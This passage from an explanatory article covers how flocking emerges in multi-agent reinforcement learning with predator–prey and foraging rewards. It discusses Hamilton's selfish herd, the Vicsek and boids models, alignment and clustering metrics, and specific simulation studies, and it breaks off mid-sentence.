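# How collective behaviour emerges from individual rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how it is explained

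## What it means for a group to form when no reward asks for it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several software agents at once in a shared environment, where each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. In some simulations the agents form groups although they receive no reward for grouping. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator–prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, put ten simulated prey and three predators in a square world. A prey animal lost one point when a predator touched it, and smaller amounts for accelerating and turning. Its score did not depend on where the other prey were. Before training, the prey moved at random. After 2,000 rounds, they travelled in flocks, close together and facing the same way.

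### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step an agent receives an observation, the part of the world it can sense, and chooses an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. In the simulation of Li and colleagues, a prey animal's observation lists its own position, velocity and heading, followed by the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six other prey, nearest first. Its action is two numbers, a forward push and a turn. The policy is the rule that turns the observation into the action, in this case a small neural network.

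Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of $\gamma$: a reward $k$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^k$, or the episode has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after any given step. Li and colleagues used 0.95, so a touch ten steps ahead counts for 0.60 of a point and one fifty steps ahead for 0.08. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and a prey animal moving at 0.5 metres per second needs forty steps to cross the world. Training therefore gives very little weight to dangers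 more than about one crossing away.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes how a policy network (the "actor") selects an agent's actions, while the evaluations of a second network, the critic, guide updates to the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow. In the predator–prey case, a prey animal acts, then receives a reward and a new observation. The training algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the old situation towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the new situation. It then shifts the policy's weights towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Over many repetitions, a touch by a predator lowers the estimate for the moment before the touch, then for the moment before that one, so a penalty for contact can come to shape what a prey animal does while the predator is still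 far away.

### What changes when many agents learn at once

A single learner usually faces a world with fixed rules. Among several learners, each agent is part of every other agent's world. A formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the dependence exact. For two agents it comes down to this:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when agent 1 takes action $a_1$ in state $s$. The right side averages over agent 2's possible actions $a_2$, weighting each by the probability that agent 2's policy $\pi_2$ chooses it given observation $o_2$. With more agents, the average covers all combinations of their actions. If any other agent's policy changes, the left side changes too, even though the physics stays the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target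 problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. While one player always plays rock, the other's best reply is paper, but that best reply changes when the first player's policy does.

At the start of training, a prey animal has no flock to join because its neighbours are wandering at random. Whether staying near them increases its reward depends on what they and the predators have learned so far. A flock therefore forms as the agents adapt to one another, and flocking can be called the best behaviour only given what the others do.

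Most swarm experiments simplify the problem through parameter sharing, in which all agents of one kind use the same policy network. Li and colleagues gave their prey a shared policy, critic and store of experience. The prey still act differently from one another because each feeds a different observation into the network. Sharing also let the researchers train ten prey and then simulate fifty with the same policy. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) describes the usual choice as either a separate network for each agent or a single policy for all, and notes that separate policies learn less from the same amount of experience.

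*Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (Brambati, Celani and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate learning. With 100 agents, both produced equally well-ordered flocks, but shared learning settled after about 30 training episodes and separate learning took longer. With 1,600 agents, the separately trained flock was less orderly and partly broke up. In this setting, at least, sharing became closer to a requirement as the flock grew.

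Sharing a policy makes it less clear what "individual" reward means. Each reward still depends on what happens to one agent, but all the agents learn from it, so a capture at the edge of a flock changes the policy of the prey in the middle.

### Three ways to obtain a flock

The oldest way to make a flock on a computer is to specify how each bird reacts to its neighbours. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, did this for animated film, where scripting every bird's path by hand was tedious and prone to error. His simulated birds, called boids, follow three rules in decreasing order of precedence: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. These rules are usually called separation, alignment and cohesion. The first two overlap, since a boid that matches its neighbours' speed and direction is unlikely to hit them soon.

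Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, cut the rules down to one. Particles move at constant speed, and at every step each takes the average direction of all particles within a radius $r$, itself included, plus a random error:

$$\theta(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

The error $\Delta\theta$ is equally likely to take any value between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. At high density and low noise, all the particles came to move in one common direction, which no rule had specified. At low density and low noise, they formed small groups, each moving in its own direction. With enough noise, they stayed disordered. *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model* (2020) notes that the change from disorder to order is a first-order transition, meaning an abrupt one, and not gradual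 as Vicsek and colleagues had thought.

These particles lived in a square with periodic boundaries, where a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, so they could never scatter for good. In unbounded space, alignment alone does not hold a group together, and some attraction is also needed. Brambati and colleagues point out that a group soon breaks up if its particles align with all others inside a fixed radius, and spreads endlessly if they align with their closest neighbours at any distance.

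A designer can instead reward a result and let the agents learn how to react to their neighbours. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019) penalised an agent one point whenever the number of neighbours within its range fell, and gave it zero otherwise. The agents learned separately and from scratch, yet all learned to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours, which is Vicsek's rule. In the version with the finest choice of angles, agents lost no neighbour in about 97 per cent of steps.

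Brambati and colleagues used a cost that depends on an agent's average distance $d$ to its neighbours,

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \frac{1}{d} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

which is lowest at $d = 1$ and rises steeply as neighbours get too close. The agents flocked in parallel. When the cost penalised only large distances, they bunched together in a disordered swarm. It took the penalty for crowding to bring out alignment, although neither version of the cost mentions heading.

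Reynolds (2026), in *EvoFlock*, reached a similar result with a genetic algorithm that tuned the fifteen parameters of a boid model. He scored spacing, speed and obstacle avoidance, but not alignment, and the boids still aligned.

These findings show which incentives produce alignment. They show less about where alignment comes from, because the design of each model already made it easy to achieve. In Durve and colleagues' model, agents could sense only the angle between their own heading and their neighbours' average heading. In Brambati and colleagues' model, agents chose at each step a mixture of two ready-made manoeuvres, one of which was alignment. The boid model in EvoFlock contains an alignment rule whose weight the algorithm could adjust.

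Durve and colleagues noted a further limit of their work. They wrote that, for an animal, keeping in touch with neighbours is secondary to avoiding predators or finding food. They ended by asking whether agents would still align if the reward covered only those primary goals.

Li and colleagues answered the question of whether groups form without a reward for grouping in the case of predators. They call a reward swarm-dependent if it contains an aggregation incentive, a term that rewards agents for being near or aligned with others, and swarm-independent if it does not. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, using the terms direct and indirect rewards, and answer the question in the case of food. Their agents earn a point for each target they find, have separate policies, and cluster under some conditions.

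This distinction is hard to apply because the incentive to group can come from the rules of the simulated world rather than from a reward term about neighbours. Li and colleagues also count as swarm-dependent some simulations with built-in predator confusion, where an attack succeeds less often when the predator has many prey in view. By that standard, deciding whether grouping was built in requires checking the whole simulation, not only the reward formula. In the foraging simulation by Muñoz-Gil and colleagues, for instance, agents cannot see food, only each other and whether another agent has recently fed.

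### Measuring whether a group has formed

Vicsek and colleagues measured order over the whole population, by adding up all the velocities and dividing the length of the result by the number of particles $N$ and their speed $v$:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

The value is near 0 when directions are random and near 1 when all particles move the same way. It is misleading when there are several flocks, because two perfectly ordered flocks of equal size heading in opposite directions cancel out and give a value of 0.

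For that reason Li and colleagues compared each agent only with its nearest neighbour. Their degree of alignment is

$$\mathrm{DoA} = \frac{1}{2TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{h}_j(t) + \mathbf{h}_k(t) \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{h}_j$ is an arrow of length one along agent $j$'s heading, $k$ is the agent nearest to $j$, and $T$ is the number of time steps. Two such arrows at an angle $\phi$ add up to an arrow of length $2\cos(\phi/2)$, so each pair contributes $\cos(\phi/2)$. Parallel neighbours score 1 and opposed neighbours 0. Random headings do not score 0, or even a half. The average of $\cos(\phi/2)$ over all angles is $2/\pi$, about 0.64. Li and colleagues' untrained prey began at about 0.65, which means no order at all, and the useful part of the scale runs from there to 1. Neighbours 90 degrees apart score 0.71, and neighbours 30 degrees apart 0.97.

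The degree of sparsity is the average distance to the nearest neighbour, divided by the largest distance $D$ that the world allows:

$$\mathrm{DoS} = \frac{1}{TND}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{x}_j(t) - \mathbf{x}_k(t) \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the position of agent $j$, and smaller values mean a denser group. This measure also needs a baseline, which changes with population size because adding agents brings neighbours closer even if none of them are grouping.

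The Clark–Evans index, which Muñoz-Gil and colleagues use, builds the baseline in. It divides the average nearest-neighbour distance $\bar d$ by the distance to expect if the same number of agents were scattered at random. With $\rho$ agents per unit of area, the chance that a circle of radius $r$ around an agent holds no other agent is $e^{-\pi\rho r^2}$, and summing that chance over all radii gives an expected distance of $1/(2\sqrt{\rho})$. So

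$$R = 2\sqrt{\rho}\,\bar d$$

A value below 1 means clustering, about 1 means random scatter, and above 1 means more even spacing than chance would produce. Random scatter is also a useful baseline for interpreting the degree of sparsity. Ten prey scattered at random over Li and colleagues' two-metre square should be about 0.32 metres from their nearest neighbours, which gives a degree of sparsity of 0.22, the value at which the training curve begins. Fifty prey scattered over the same square would have a degree of sparsity of 0.10 without any grouping.

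Agents travelling in tight, parallel pairs would look like a swarm on all three nearest-neighbour measures, even if the pairs were scattered across the world. Reynolds, who scored spacing by the nearest neighbour alone, ran into this problem. When he moved boids tuned in a cluttered enclosure into open space, they broke up into small subflocks that headed off in different directions. The average distance to the centre of the whole group, which Brambati and colleagues report, would reveal such scattering.

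### Three questions about a trained flock

Someone who asks why the prey flock may want to know how grouping benefits the individual. Answering that means comparing returns to see whether a prey animal loses fewer points inside the group than outside it, given what the other agents do. The result depends on the reward, the physics of the world and the other agents' behaviour. Reynolds had already separated this question from his flocking rules in 1987. He listed protection from predators, a wider search for food, and social and mating advantages as reasons why real birds flock, but his program included none of them.

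The same words may instead be a question about what the policy computes, that is, which observations change the action and how. An experimenter could answer that by giving one network a set of invented observations, without running a group. Or they may be a question about how the actions combine, that is, why fifty agents that each respond in a given way settle into a flock rather than a ring or an even scatter.

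The Vicsek model accounts for the flocking pattern about as completely as any model does, and each particle only averages its neighbours' directions. But being in the flock neither helps nor harms a particle, so the model cannot explain why an animal would follow the rule.

Agents can learn to flock even when another behaviour would earn them more reward. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) trained agents to escape a predator, copying one learned policy to all of them after each episode. The agents learned to flock, although they would have earned more reward by turning away from the predator and ignoring the flock. The researchers were surprised that training did not find this better policy. Assuming that the agents would learn the most rewarding policy would therefore have led to errors both in predicting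 their behaviour from the rewards and in inferring the rewards from their behaviour.

A group's appearance is an equally poor guide to what the network computes. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained predator–prey policies without the inputs that report neighbours' headings, and the prey still aligned. These networks cannot average headings they don't receive, although a person watching the prey would probably guess that they follow something like Vicsek's rule, in which each agent adopts the average heading of its neighbours. The agents of Durve and colleagues do follow that rule, and they also align.

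Mi and colleagues explain collective behaviour in two steps, first linking what an agent observes to what it does, then linking what it does to what the group does. For the second step, they draw an Agent Response Map, which shows what the trained network would output for a virtual agent placed at each point in space. They criticise methods that restate a policy as rules because these don't explain why the behaviour evolves. Their own two steps don't fully explain this either. The map indicates that prey gather along lines equally far from two predators, but a separate comparison of returns would be needed to find out whether a prey animal that left the line would be caught more often.

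## Grouping learned from a reward for escaping predators

In *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971), W. D. Hamilton explained why prey might group, long before anyone trained simulated prey. At the time, some theorists still explained herds and flocks by their benefit to the species. Minasandra (2020), in *'Geometry for the Selfish Herd' by William D Hamilton*, credits Hamilton with perhaps the first coherent account of how natural selection on individuals could produce animal groups.

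### Frogs on a ring

Hamilton's example is a circular lily pond with frogs sitting around the rim and a snake that may surface anywhere along it and takes the nearest frog. A frog's domain of danger is the stretch of rim closer to it than to any other frog, which is half the gap to its neighbour on each side. With gaps of 10 and 4, the domain is 5 + 2 = 7. Moving between the same two neighbours does not help the frog, because it shortens one gap by as much as it lengthens the other. But if the frog jumps between two others that sit 2 apart, its domain shrinks to 1, wherever in that gap it lands. If the snake is equally likely to surface at any point, the jump cuts the frog's risk to a seventh of what it was.

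The jump only redistributes the danger, because every point on the rim is nearest to some frog and so the domains always add up to the length of the rim. The two frogs left behind now have a gap of 14 between them. On that side, one frog's share grows from 5 to 7 and the other's from 2 to 7, so their domains grow by 7 in total. The domain of the frog that jumped shrinks by 6, and the domains of its two new neighbours shrink by a total of 1. If every frog keeps jumping into narrower gaps, the frogs end up in a heap, with the same average domain as when they sat far apart.

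On open ground the domain becomes an area. *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals* (Monter, Heuthe and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the animal's cell in a Voronoi diagram, the polygon of points closer to that animal than to any other. An animal on the outer edge of a herd can have an unbounded cell, which would make the animal's danger infinite. *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds* avoids this by limiting the domain to the range within which the predator can detect and catch prey.

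When the predator's range is limited, a selfish move can also help the group. Suppose the snake can strike no further than 3 units along the rim. The frog with gaps of 10 and 4 then starts with a domain of 3 + 2 = 5, and the same jump still reduces it to 1. Of the two frogs it leaves behind, one already had the full 3 units of danger on that side, and the other goes from 2 to 3. The domains of its new neighbours again shrink by 1 in total. Total danger falls by 4, because the snake now has more places to surface where no frog is in reach.

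This geometry shows which positions are safe, but not how an animal with limited senses should reach one. In Hamilton's model, animals approach their nearest neighbour. With limited domains, a rule that minimises travelling time does better, according to *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds*. Monter and colleagues let simulated prey learn how to move, but as Li and colleagues point out, those prey earned more reward as their domain shrank, so the reward already encouraged gathering. *Learned emergence in selfish collective motion* (2019) trained a neural network to reproduce the movement of selfish prey in a rule-based model. Its success suggests that a network can carry out such a strategy, but the study didn't test whether a penalty for capture would lead a network to learn one.

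### Dilution and confusion

A group can also protect its members in ways that do not depend on pushing danger onto a neighbour. It helps to split the risk into two factors:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{attacked}) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{attacked})$$

Dilution lowers the first factor. If a predator takes one animal from a group of $N$, each member's chance of being the victim is $1/N$. *Birds of a feather flock together* describes this effect for starlings. Group members benefit only if attacks increase more slowly than group size. If a flock of fifty attracted fifty times as many attacks as a lone bird, its members would get no benefit from dilution.

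Predator confusion lowers the second factor because a predator has trouble following one animal among many. In *Moving in groups*, Scott-Samuel, Holmes and colleagues (2015) describe the proposed cause as a bottleneck in processing information. They argue that if competition for attention is confined to the part of the view around the target, local density should matter more than group size.

The selfish herd also acts on the first factor, but it redistributes attacks within the group. Morrell and James, in *Effect of ecology on strategies for aggregation in animals*, note that dilution and confusion benefit every member, whereas an animal in a selfish herd lowers its risk at the expense of those around it. Position within the group is therefore the variable to measure. *Selfish herd effects in aggregated caterpillars and their interaction with warning signals* notes that the hypothesis predicts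 the greatest risk at the edge and the least at the centre.

Field data can sometimes separate the two factors. *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats* analysed 228 attacks on bats flying either alone or in a dense column. About one attack in ten was on a lone bat, although bats in the column outnumbered lone ones by more than 500 to 1. A lone bat was therefore more than fifty times as likely to be attacked as a bat in the column. Once a hawk had attacked, its chance of a catch did not differ significantly between lone bats and those in the column. There was therefore no sign of confusion, and the column protected bats by reducing the number of attacks per bat. The data do not show how much of this reduction came from dilution and how much from keeping away from the edge.

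Hamilton's geometry concerns only where animals are, so it does not explain why animals in a group should face the same way. *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk* offers one possible reason. In an experiment with schooling fish, predators more often targeted fish with larger limited domains and fish that were poorly aligned with their neighbours.

### What evolved prey do when only one benefit is available

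Simulations let researchers switch these benefits on and off. Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve the controllers of fifty prey and one predator. To model confusion, they made each attack succeed with probability $1/n$, where $n$ was the number of prey the predator could see within 30 units of its target, including the target. With this rule, cohesive swarms evolved in 70 per cent of runs, and an average of 34.7 prey survived. Without it, prey scattered in every run, and an average of 25.5 survived. Narrowing the predator's view to 60 degrees also eliminated swarming, because the predator then rarely saw enough prey at once to be confused.

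All fifty prey in a run were copies of one controller, and the algorithm scored that controller by how many copies survived. A copy that saved itself by exposing another therefore did not raise the score. The scoring was designed this way to rule out the selfish herd as an explanation for grouping.

*Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (Olson, Knoester and Adami, 2013) reports a companion experiment in which each prey had its own controller and was scored by its own survival. Cohesive swarms took more than 5,000 generations to evolve when predators attacked the prey nearest to a random point, as in Hamilton's pond, but fewer than 1,000 when they attacked from outside the group. When predators evolved alongside the prey, the prey grouped only if crowding lowered the predators' chance of a catch and the predators were faster than the prey. Under those conditions,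 each prey had an average of 26.2 others within 30 units, compared with 3.9 when crowding did not lower the predators' chance of a catch.

Li and colleagues' prey grouped even though the researchers had not made crowds harder to attack. This conflicts with the earlier evidence, which suggests that without such a design choice, prey should scatter when predators adapt to them.

### Training predators and prey together

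Li and colleagues trained their ten prey and three predators at the same time. Each step of contact earned the predator one point, just as it cost the prey one. The touched animal stayed in the simulation, and the researchers compare prolonged contact to a predator feeding while its victim bleeds. Both kinds also paid for moving:

$$r_{\text{move}} = -0.01\,|a_F| - 0.1\,|a_R|$$

Here $a_F$ is the forward push and $a_R$ the rate of turning. The movement penalty is at most 0.01 points a step for pushing and 0.05 for turning, so a prey animal loses as many points in twenty steps of turning at the maximum rate as in one step of contact with a predator. The movement penalty alone cannot explain the flocks, because prey trained without predators did not group.

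In most runs, every agent could sense across the whole world but perceived only the six nearest agents of each kind, a number the researchers took from field studies of birds. In tests with fifty prey, each prey animal therefore responded to at most six of the other forty-nine, so any larger pattern had to arise through chains of neighbours responding to one another.

The training method is a modified version of multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). "Deterministic" means that the policy network, written $\mu$, outputs one particular action for each observation instead of a set of probabilities. During training the program adds random noise to that action so that the agents try alternatives. It stores every observation, action, reward and following observation in a memory of up to 500,000 entries, one memory for prey and another for predators. It then repeatedly draws 256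 entries at random and uses them to improve the critic $Q$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. The target for the critic is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(o', \mu'(o')\big)$$

where $o'$ is the next observation, and $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are copies of the two networks that follow the originals slowly, by one per cent at each update. The slow copies keep the target from jumping about while all the agents are changing. Finally, the program adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

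$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \nabla_\theta\, \mu(o_j)\; \nabla_a Q(o_j, a)\Big|_{a=\mu(o_j)}$$

with $S = 256$. The second factor measures how the estimated return would change if the agent pushed or turned slightly more. The first shows which weights would produce that change in action. In the original MADDPG the critic sees what all the agents observe and do. Li and colleagues restricted it to a single agent's own observation and action, on the grounds that living animals also have only local information.

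That restriction affects whether a selfish herd can form. The prey share one policy, much as Olson's fifty copies shared one controller, but their policy can still learn to be selfish because the two methods assign credit differently. Olson and colleagues scored a controller by the survival of the whole group, so a move that merely passed danger to another animal would cancel out. In the update above, each entry records only how one animal's action affected that same animal's reward. The frog that jumped into the narrow gap would make the shared policy more likely to choose jumping, and the losses of the frogs it left would enter the memory as consequences of those frogs' own actions.

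### How strongly the prey grouped

Over 2,000 training episodes, the average distance to the nearest neighbour (the degree of sparsity) fell from 22 per cent of the largest possible distance (roughly 0.31 metres) to about 19 per cent (roughly 0.27 metres). The degree of alignment rose from 0.65 to about 0.82. Random headings give a value of 0.64, so the prey ended about halfway between disorder and perfect alignment. Spacing changed less, with neighbours ending about 14 per cent closer than they would be if the prey were scattered at random.

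These figures average over whole episodes, including the opening seconds in which prey start at random positions and have not yet come together. When Li and colleagues followed trained prey through a single episode, sparsity fell to about 15 per cent and alignment reached about 0.96, the score of two neighbours heading some 33 degrees apart. Established flocks were thus clearly ordered and about a third denser, by nearest-neighbour distance, than chance. (Fifty prey scattered at random would start at about 10 per cent, so a fall to 15 must come from a smaller population, presumably the ten used in training.)

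The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. Predators and prey normally had the same top speed. Making predators faster, at a ratio of 5 to 3, lowered sparsity to 18 per cent and raised alignment to about 0.85, which fits the idea that greater danger produces tighter groups. Reversing the ratio, so that prey were faster, lowered sparsity further, to around 17 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that athletic prey can evade predators without breaking formation. That is plausible, but it means that a flock's density does not simply increase with the danger its members are in.

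Grouping was weaker when agents could sense only up to a third of the largest possible distance, with sparsity settling at about 20.5 per cent and alignment at 0.75. The runs do not show whether this happened because prey saw fewer neighbours to follow or because predators found fewer prey to chase. Flocks emerged slightly more slowly when training used one predator instead of three.

All these flocks formed in a world with joined edges. Li and colleagues also put the animals in a walled square. To make training faster, they replaced the learning predators with ones programmed to turn towards the nearest prey and move at full speed. When there was no penalty for touching a wall, the prey flocked much as before but gathered along the walls. When each contact carried a penalty of 0.1 points, they circled. Li and colleagues propose that circling lets prey stay in one place while evading predators,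 as fish might do around a reef they do not want to leave.

The limits on movement may have contributed to the circling too. A prey animal moving at the top speed of 0.5 metres per second and turning at the maximum rate of 0.5 radians per second follows a circle about one metre in radius, and the square is two metres wide. To keep its speed and stay off the walls, an animal has little choice but to circle, and several animals circling in the same direction will avoid collisions with each other. Li and colleagues did not vary the turning limit, so it is unclear how much of the circling comes from the threat of predators and how much from the size of the square.

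### What the predators learned, and a hypothesis about why prey flock

The predators were rewarded only for contact, but they also developed recognisable tactics. One predator chasing a single animal slowed and stalled when its target merged into a flock, which Li and colleagues interpret as confusion. Predators also often drove into the middle of a flock, scattered it and chased the animals that became isolated, so they frequently made their catches at the edge.

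If the stalling was confusion, it came from the limits of the predator's own network rather than from a rule like Olson's, and it would be a real benefit of grouping that nobody designed. But the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues illustrate these tactics with individual episodes, and the one that shows confusion lasts three time steps, or three tenths of a second. They do not report how often attacks failed on prey inside a flock compared with prey outside it, or how much more contact animals at the edge suffered. Without those rates, the experiment cannot distinguish confusion from dilution or the selfish herd.

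Li and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, that flocking is largely an outcome of "passive space extrusion and polarization induced by predators". In this account, predators make part of the world dangerous and force the prey into what is left. Prey fleeing the same predators end up in the same safe area, heading the same way, even if they gain nothing from having neighbours. This would also help explain the disagreement with Olson and colleagues, whose prey scattered from predators that evolved with them. Olson's simulation had four predators to a hundred prey, while Li's had three predators to ten prey in training, so each of Li's prey was more likely to be caught between several predators. But the simulations differ in many other ways. For example, Olson's predators moved three times as fast as the prey and removed those they caught.

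Li and colleagues did not test their hypothesis directly, because they did not measure how much safe space the predators left or check whether prey were closer together than that space required. The hypothesis also fits poorly with another of their observations. Trained prey still align after the predators have gone, which the researchers take as a sign that flocking is a learned strategy for avoiding predators. Prey that were only being squeezed together should have no reason to keep aligning. Mi and colleagues later found that prey gather midway between predators, as extrusion would predict, but this finding does not show whether prey benefit from company there.

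### Prey that learn against a fixed predator

When predators learn too, it is hard to tell which of their behaviours makes grouping advantageous. Two other experiments used a predator whose fixed behaviour was designed to give grouped prey an advantage.

Hahn and colleagues, in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated one predator and ten prey in a square whose opposite edges were joined. If several prey were within a certain distance, the predator picked one at random and followed it for a set time. Otherwise it chased the nearest. The predator moved at the same speed as the prey but occasionally dashed, so that it could catch an animal that simply kept running. Prey could control only their direction. They earned one point for every step they survived and lost 1,000 when caught.

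In terms of the two factors above, the predator's rule works mainly as dilution, although the researchers describe the predator as distracted by multiple prey. An animal alone near the predator is certain to become its target, while one with four others nearby has a one-in-five chance. Other prey nearby affect which animal the predator chases but don't make the catch more likely to fail. By Li and colleagues' standard, the design is therefore swarm-dependent.

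Only one of the ten animals learned at any time, and the others used copies of its policy. Hahn and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, one that chose among five turning angles and one that could choose any angle. Both used a discount factor of 0.999999, so a capture 10,000 steps away counted 99 per cent as much as an immediate one. In Li's simulation, a touch fifty steps away counted 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. Prey learned to flock in both simulations, although they optimised over very different stretches of time.

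To measure grouping, Hahn and colleagues put forty trained animals in the same space and ran DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and labels the remaining animals as noise. They compared the learned policies with Reynolds's boids, to which they added a force away from the predator, and with TurnAway, the more rewarding policy that training had missed. In TurnAway, each animal heads away from the predator and ignores the flock. The learned policies produced clusters similar in number and size to those of the boids, and the policy with free choice of angle tended to form a single large cluster. TurnAway left many animals unclustered.

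The learned flocks were less orderly than the boids. The animals tended to quiver, and they gathered along the line farthest from the predator, circling there until it came their way. The edges of the space are joined, so moving past that line would have brought them closer to the predator again. Average distances within clusters were almost the same for all the policies, but this comparison is not very informative because the clustering algorithm selects for density. The learned animals still bunched together when the experimenters fixed the predator in one spot, which is stronger evidence that they were not just running in the same direction.

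Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that a predator choosing its target at random behaves inconsistently. They instead gave theirs a short memory, and it chased whichever animal had most recently entered its field of vision. A hunted animal could therefore escape by leading the predator past others. The prey were 20 per cent slower than the predator, had solid bodies that could collide, and lived in a walled space with four items of food. Each prey animal gained 0.5 points for eating, and lost 1 for being caught and 0.5 for hitting a wall.

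Ivanov and Palamas compared prey that could sense only their surroundings with prey that always knew where the predator was. The paper's results and conclusions contradict each other. In the results, prey with local information show "near-perfect grouping" and prey with global information generally do not group, but in the conclusions the locally informed prey live alone and the globally informed prey form groups. The two sections also differ on which prey the predator caught less often. It is therefore unclear from this experiment how information about the predator affects grouping.

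They also conclude that dilution appears sufficient for groups to form and that confusion matters more for complex social behaviour. Their design could not have shown either, even with consistent results. Both sets of prey faced the same predator with the same memory, so no comparison removes confusion while keeping dilution. Both also searched for the same few items of food, so some of the crowding may have been unrelated to the predator. Olson's experiments are much better evidence because they changed only the capture rule.

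### Later work: more algorithms, and rewards that evolve

Mi and colleagues reused the rewards from the 2023 experiment and report that collective behaviour emerges both with MADDPG and with MAPPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. This makes it less likely that flocking is a quirk of one training method, but they do not compare how strongly the prey grouped under each. The study is also not an independent replication, because its team includes all three researchers from the 2023 experiment.

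In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) went further and let the reward itself evolve. They simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators that ate, aged, reproduced and died. Each newborn inherited, with mutations, four numbers that set how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Each animal had its own network and learned from scratch to maximise its inherited reward. An animal whose reward led it to behave poorly was likely to leave fewer offspring.

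In most of the five runs under standard conditions, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey. Li and colleagues kept this kind of aggregation incentive out of their reward, but here it came from selection, not a designer. Survival pressure can therefore produce groups either because animals learn within their lifetimes that company is safer, or because they are born finding company rewarding, as their ancestors survived that way. As Kanagawa and Doya point out, an individual cannot learn from its own death, an obstacle that evolution avoids. The obstacle did not arise in Hahn's simulation, because the penalty for capture still shaped the policy that prey used in later episodes, even though the captured animal's life had ended.

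Prey could succeed by grouping or by avoiding each other. In one run, they split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One stayed in larger groups and, on average, had a positive reward for seeing predators. The other had a negative reward for seeing either predators or prey, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps, but the solitary lineage became more numerous between 8 and 9 million. Other runs also contained both prey with a negative reward for seeing predators and prey with a positive one, in different proportions.

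The balance depended on what threatened the animals. When predators had wider mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to other prey. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that drained energy, the reward for seeing other animals became negative in every run they analysed. Even with predators present, more prey evolved to avoid each other as food became scarcer, apparently because competition for food then mattered more than protection.

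## Grouping learned from a reward for finding food

Food often gives animals a reason to keep apart, as it did for Kanagawa and Doya's prey when there was too little of it. But a neighbour that has just eaten also shows where food is. Suppose a forager searching alone takes $T$ steps on average to find food, and it sees another forager, $d$ steps away, that has just fed. If it goes there, it finds food with probability $p$, and otherwise it has to start searching again. The detour then takes $d + (1-p)T$ steps on average, which is quicker than searching alone when

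$$d < pT$$

If $T$ is 25 and the neighbour is 6 steps away, the detour is worthwhile as long as $p$, the chance of food on arrival, is above 24 per cent. The forager gains nothing from company itself. It ends up near others because they are near food or have followed the same clue, and a crowd can even lower $p$ by eating all the food before the forager arrives.

### Agents that see each other but not the food

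Muñoz-Gil and colleagues built a simulation in which other agents are the only visible clue to where food is. The agents move one unit per step in a square 50 units wide whose opposite edges are joined. Most experiments scatter 100 fixed targets at random across the square. An agent that comes within 0.5 units of a target collects it and earns one point. The target is then empty for $\tau$ steps (the depletion time). Other agents can see that the collector has fed for $\tau_R$ steps (the tag time).

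Each agent sees a 45-degree cone ahead of it, out to a distance called the visual range, $r_v$. Its observation takes one of three values: no agents in view, agents in view but none that have recently fed, or at least one recently fed agent in view. The observation does not include how many agents are in view or how far away they are.

At each step an agent either continues straight or turns in a random direction, so it cannot steer towards a neighbour. The most it can do is keep going when a fed agent happens to be in front of it. From 5 units away, a straight path hits a target only if it is aimed within about 6 degrees of it, while the cone extends 22.5 degrees to each side. A single straight run would therefore succeed about one time in four, even if the fed agent had stayed where it ate.

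The agent's other input is a counter of the steps since its last turn. If $q_c$ is the probability of continuing when the counter stands at $c$, the probability that a straight run lasts exactly $n$ steps is

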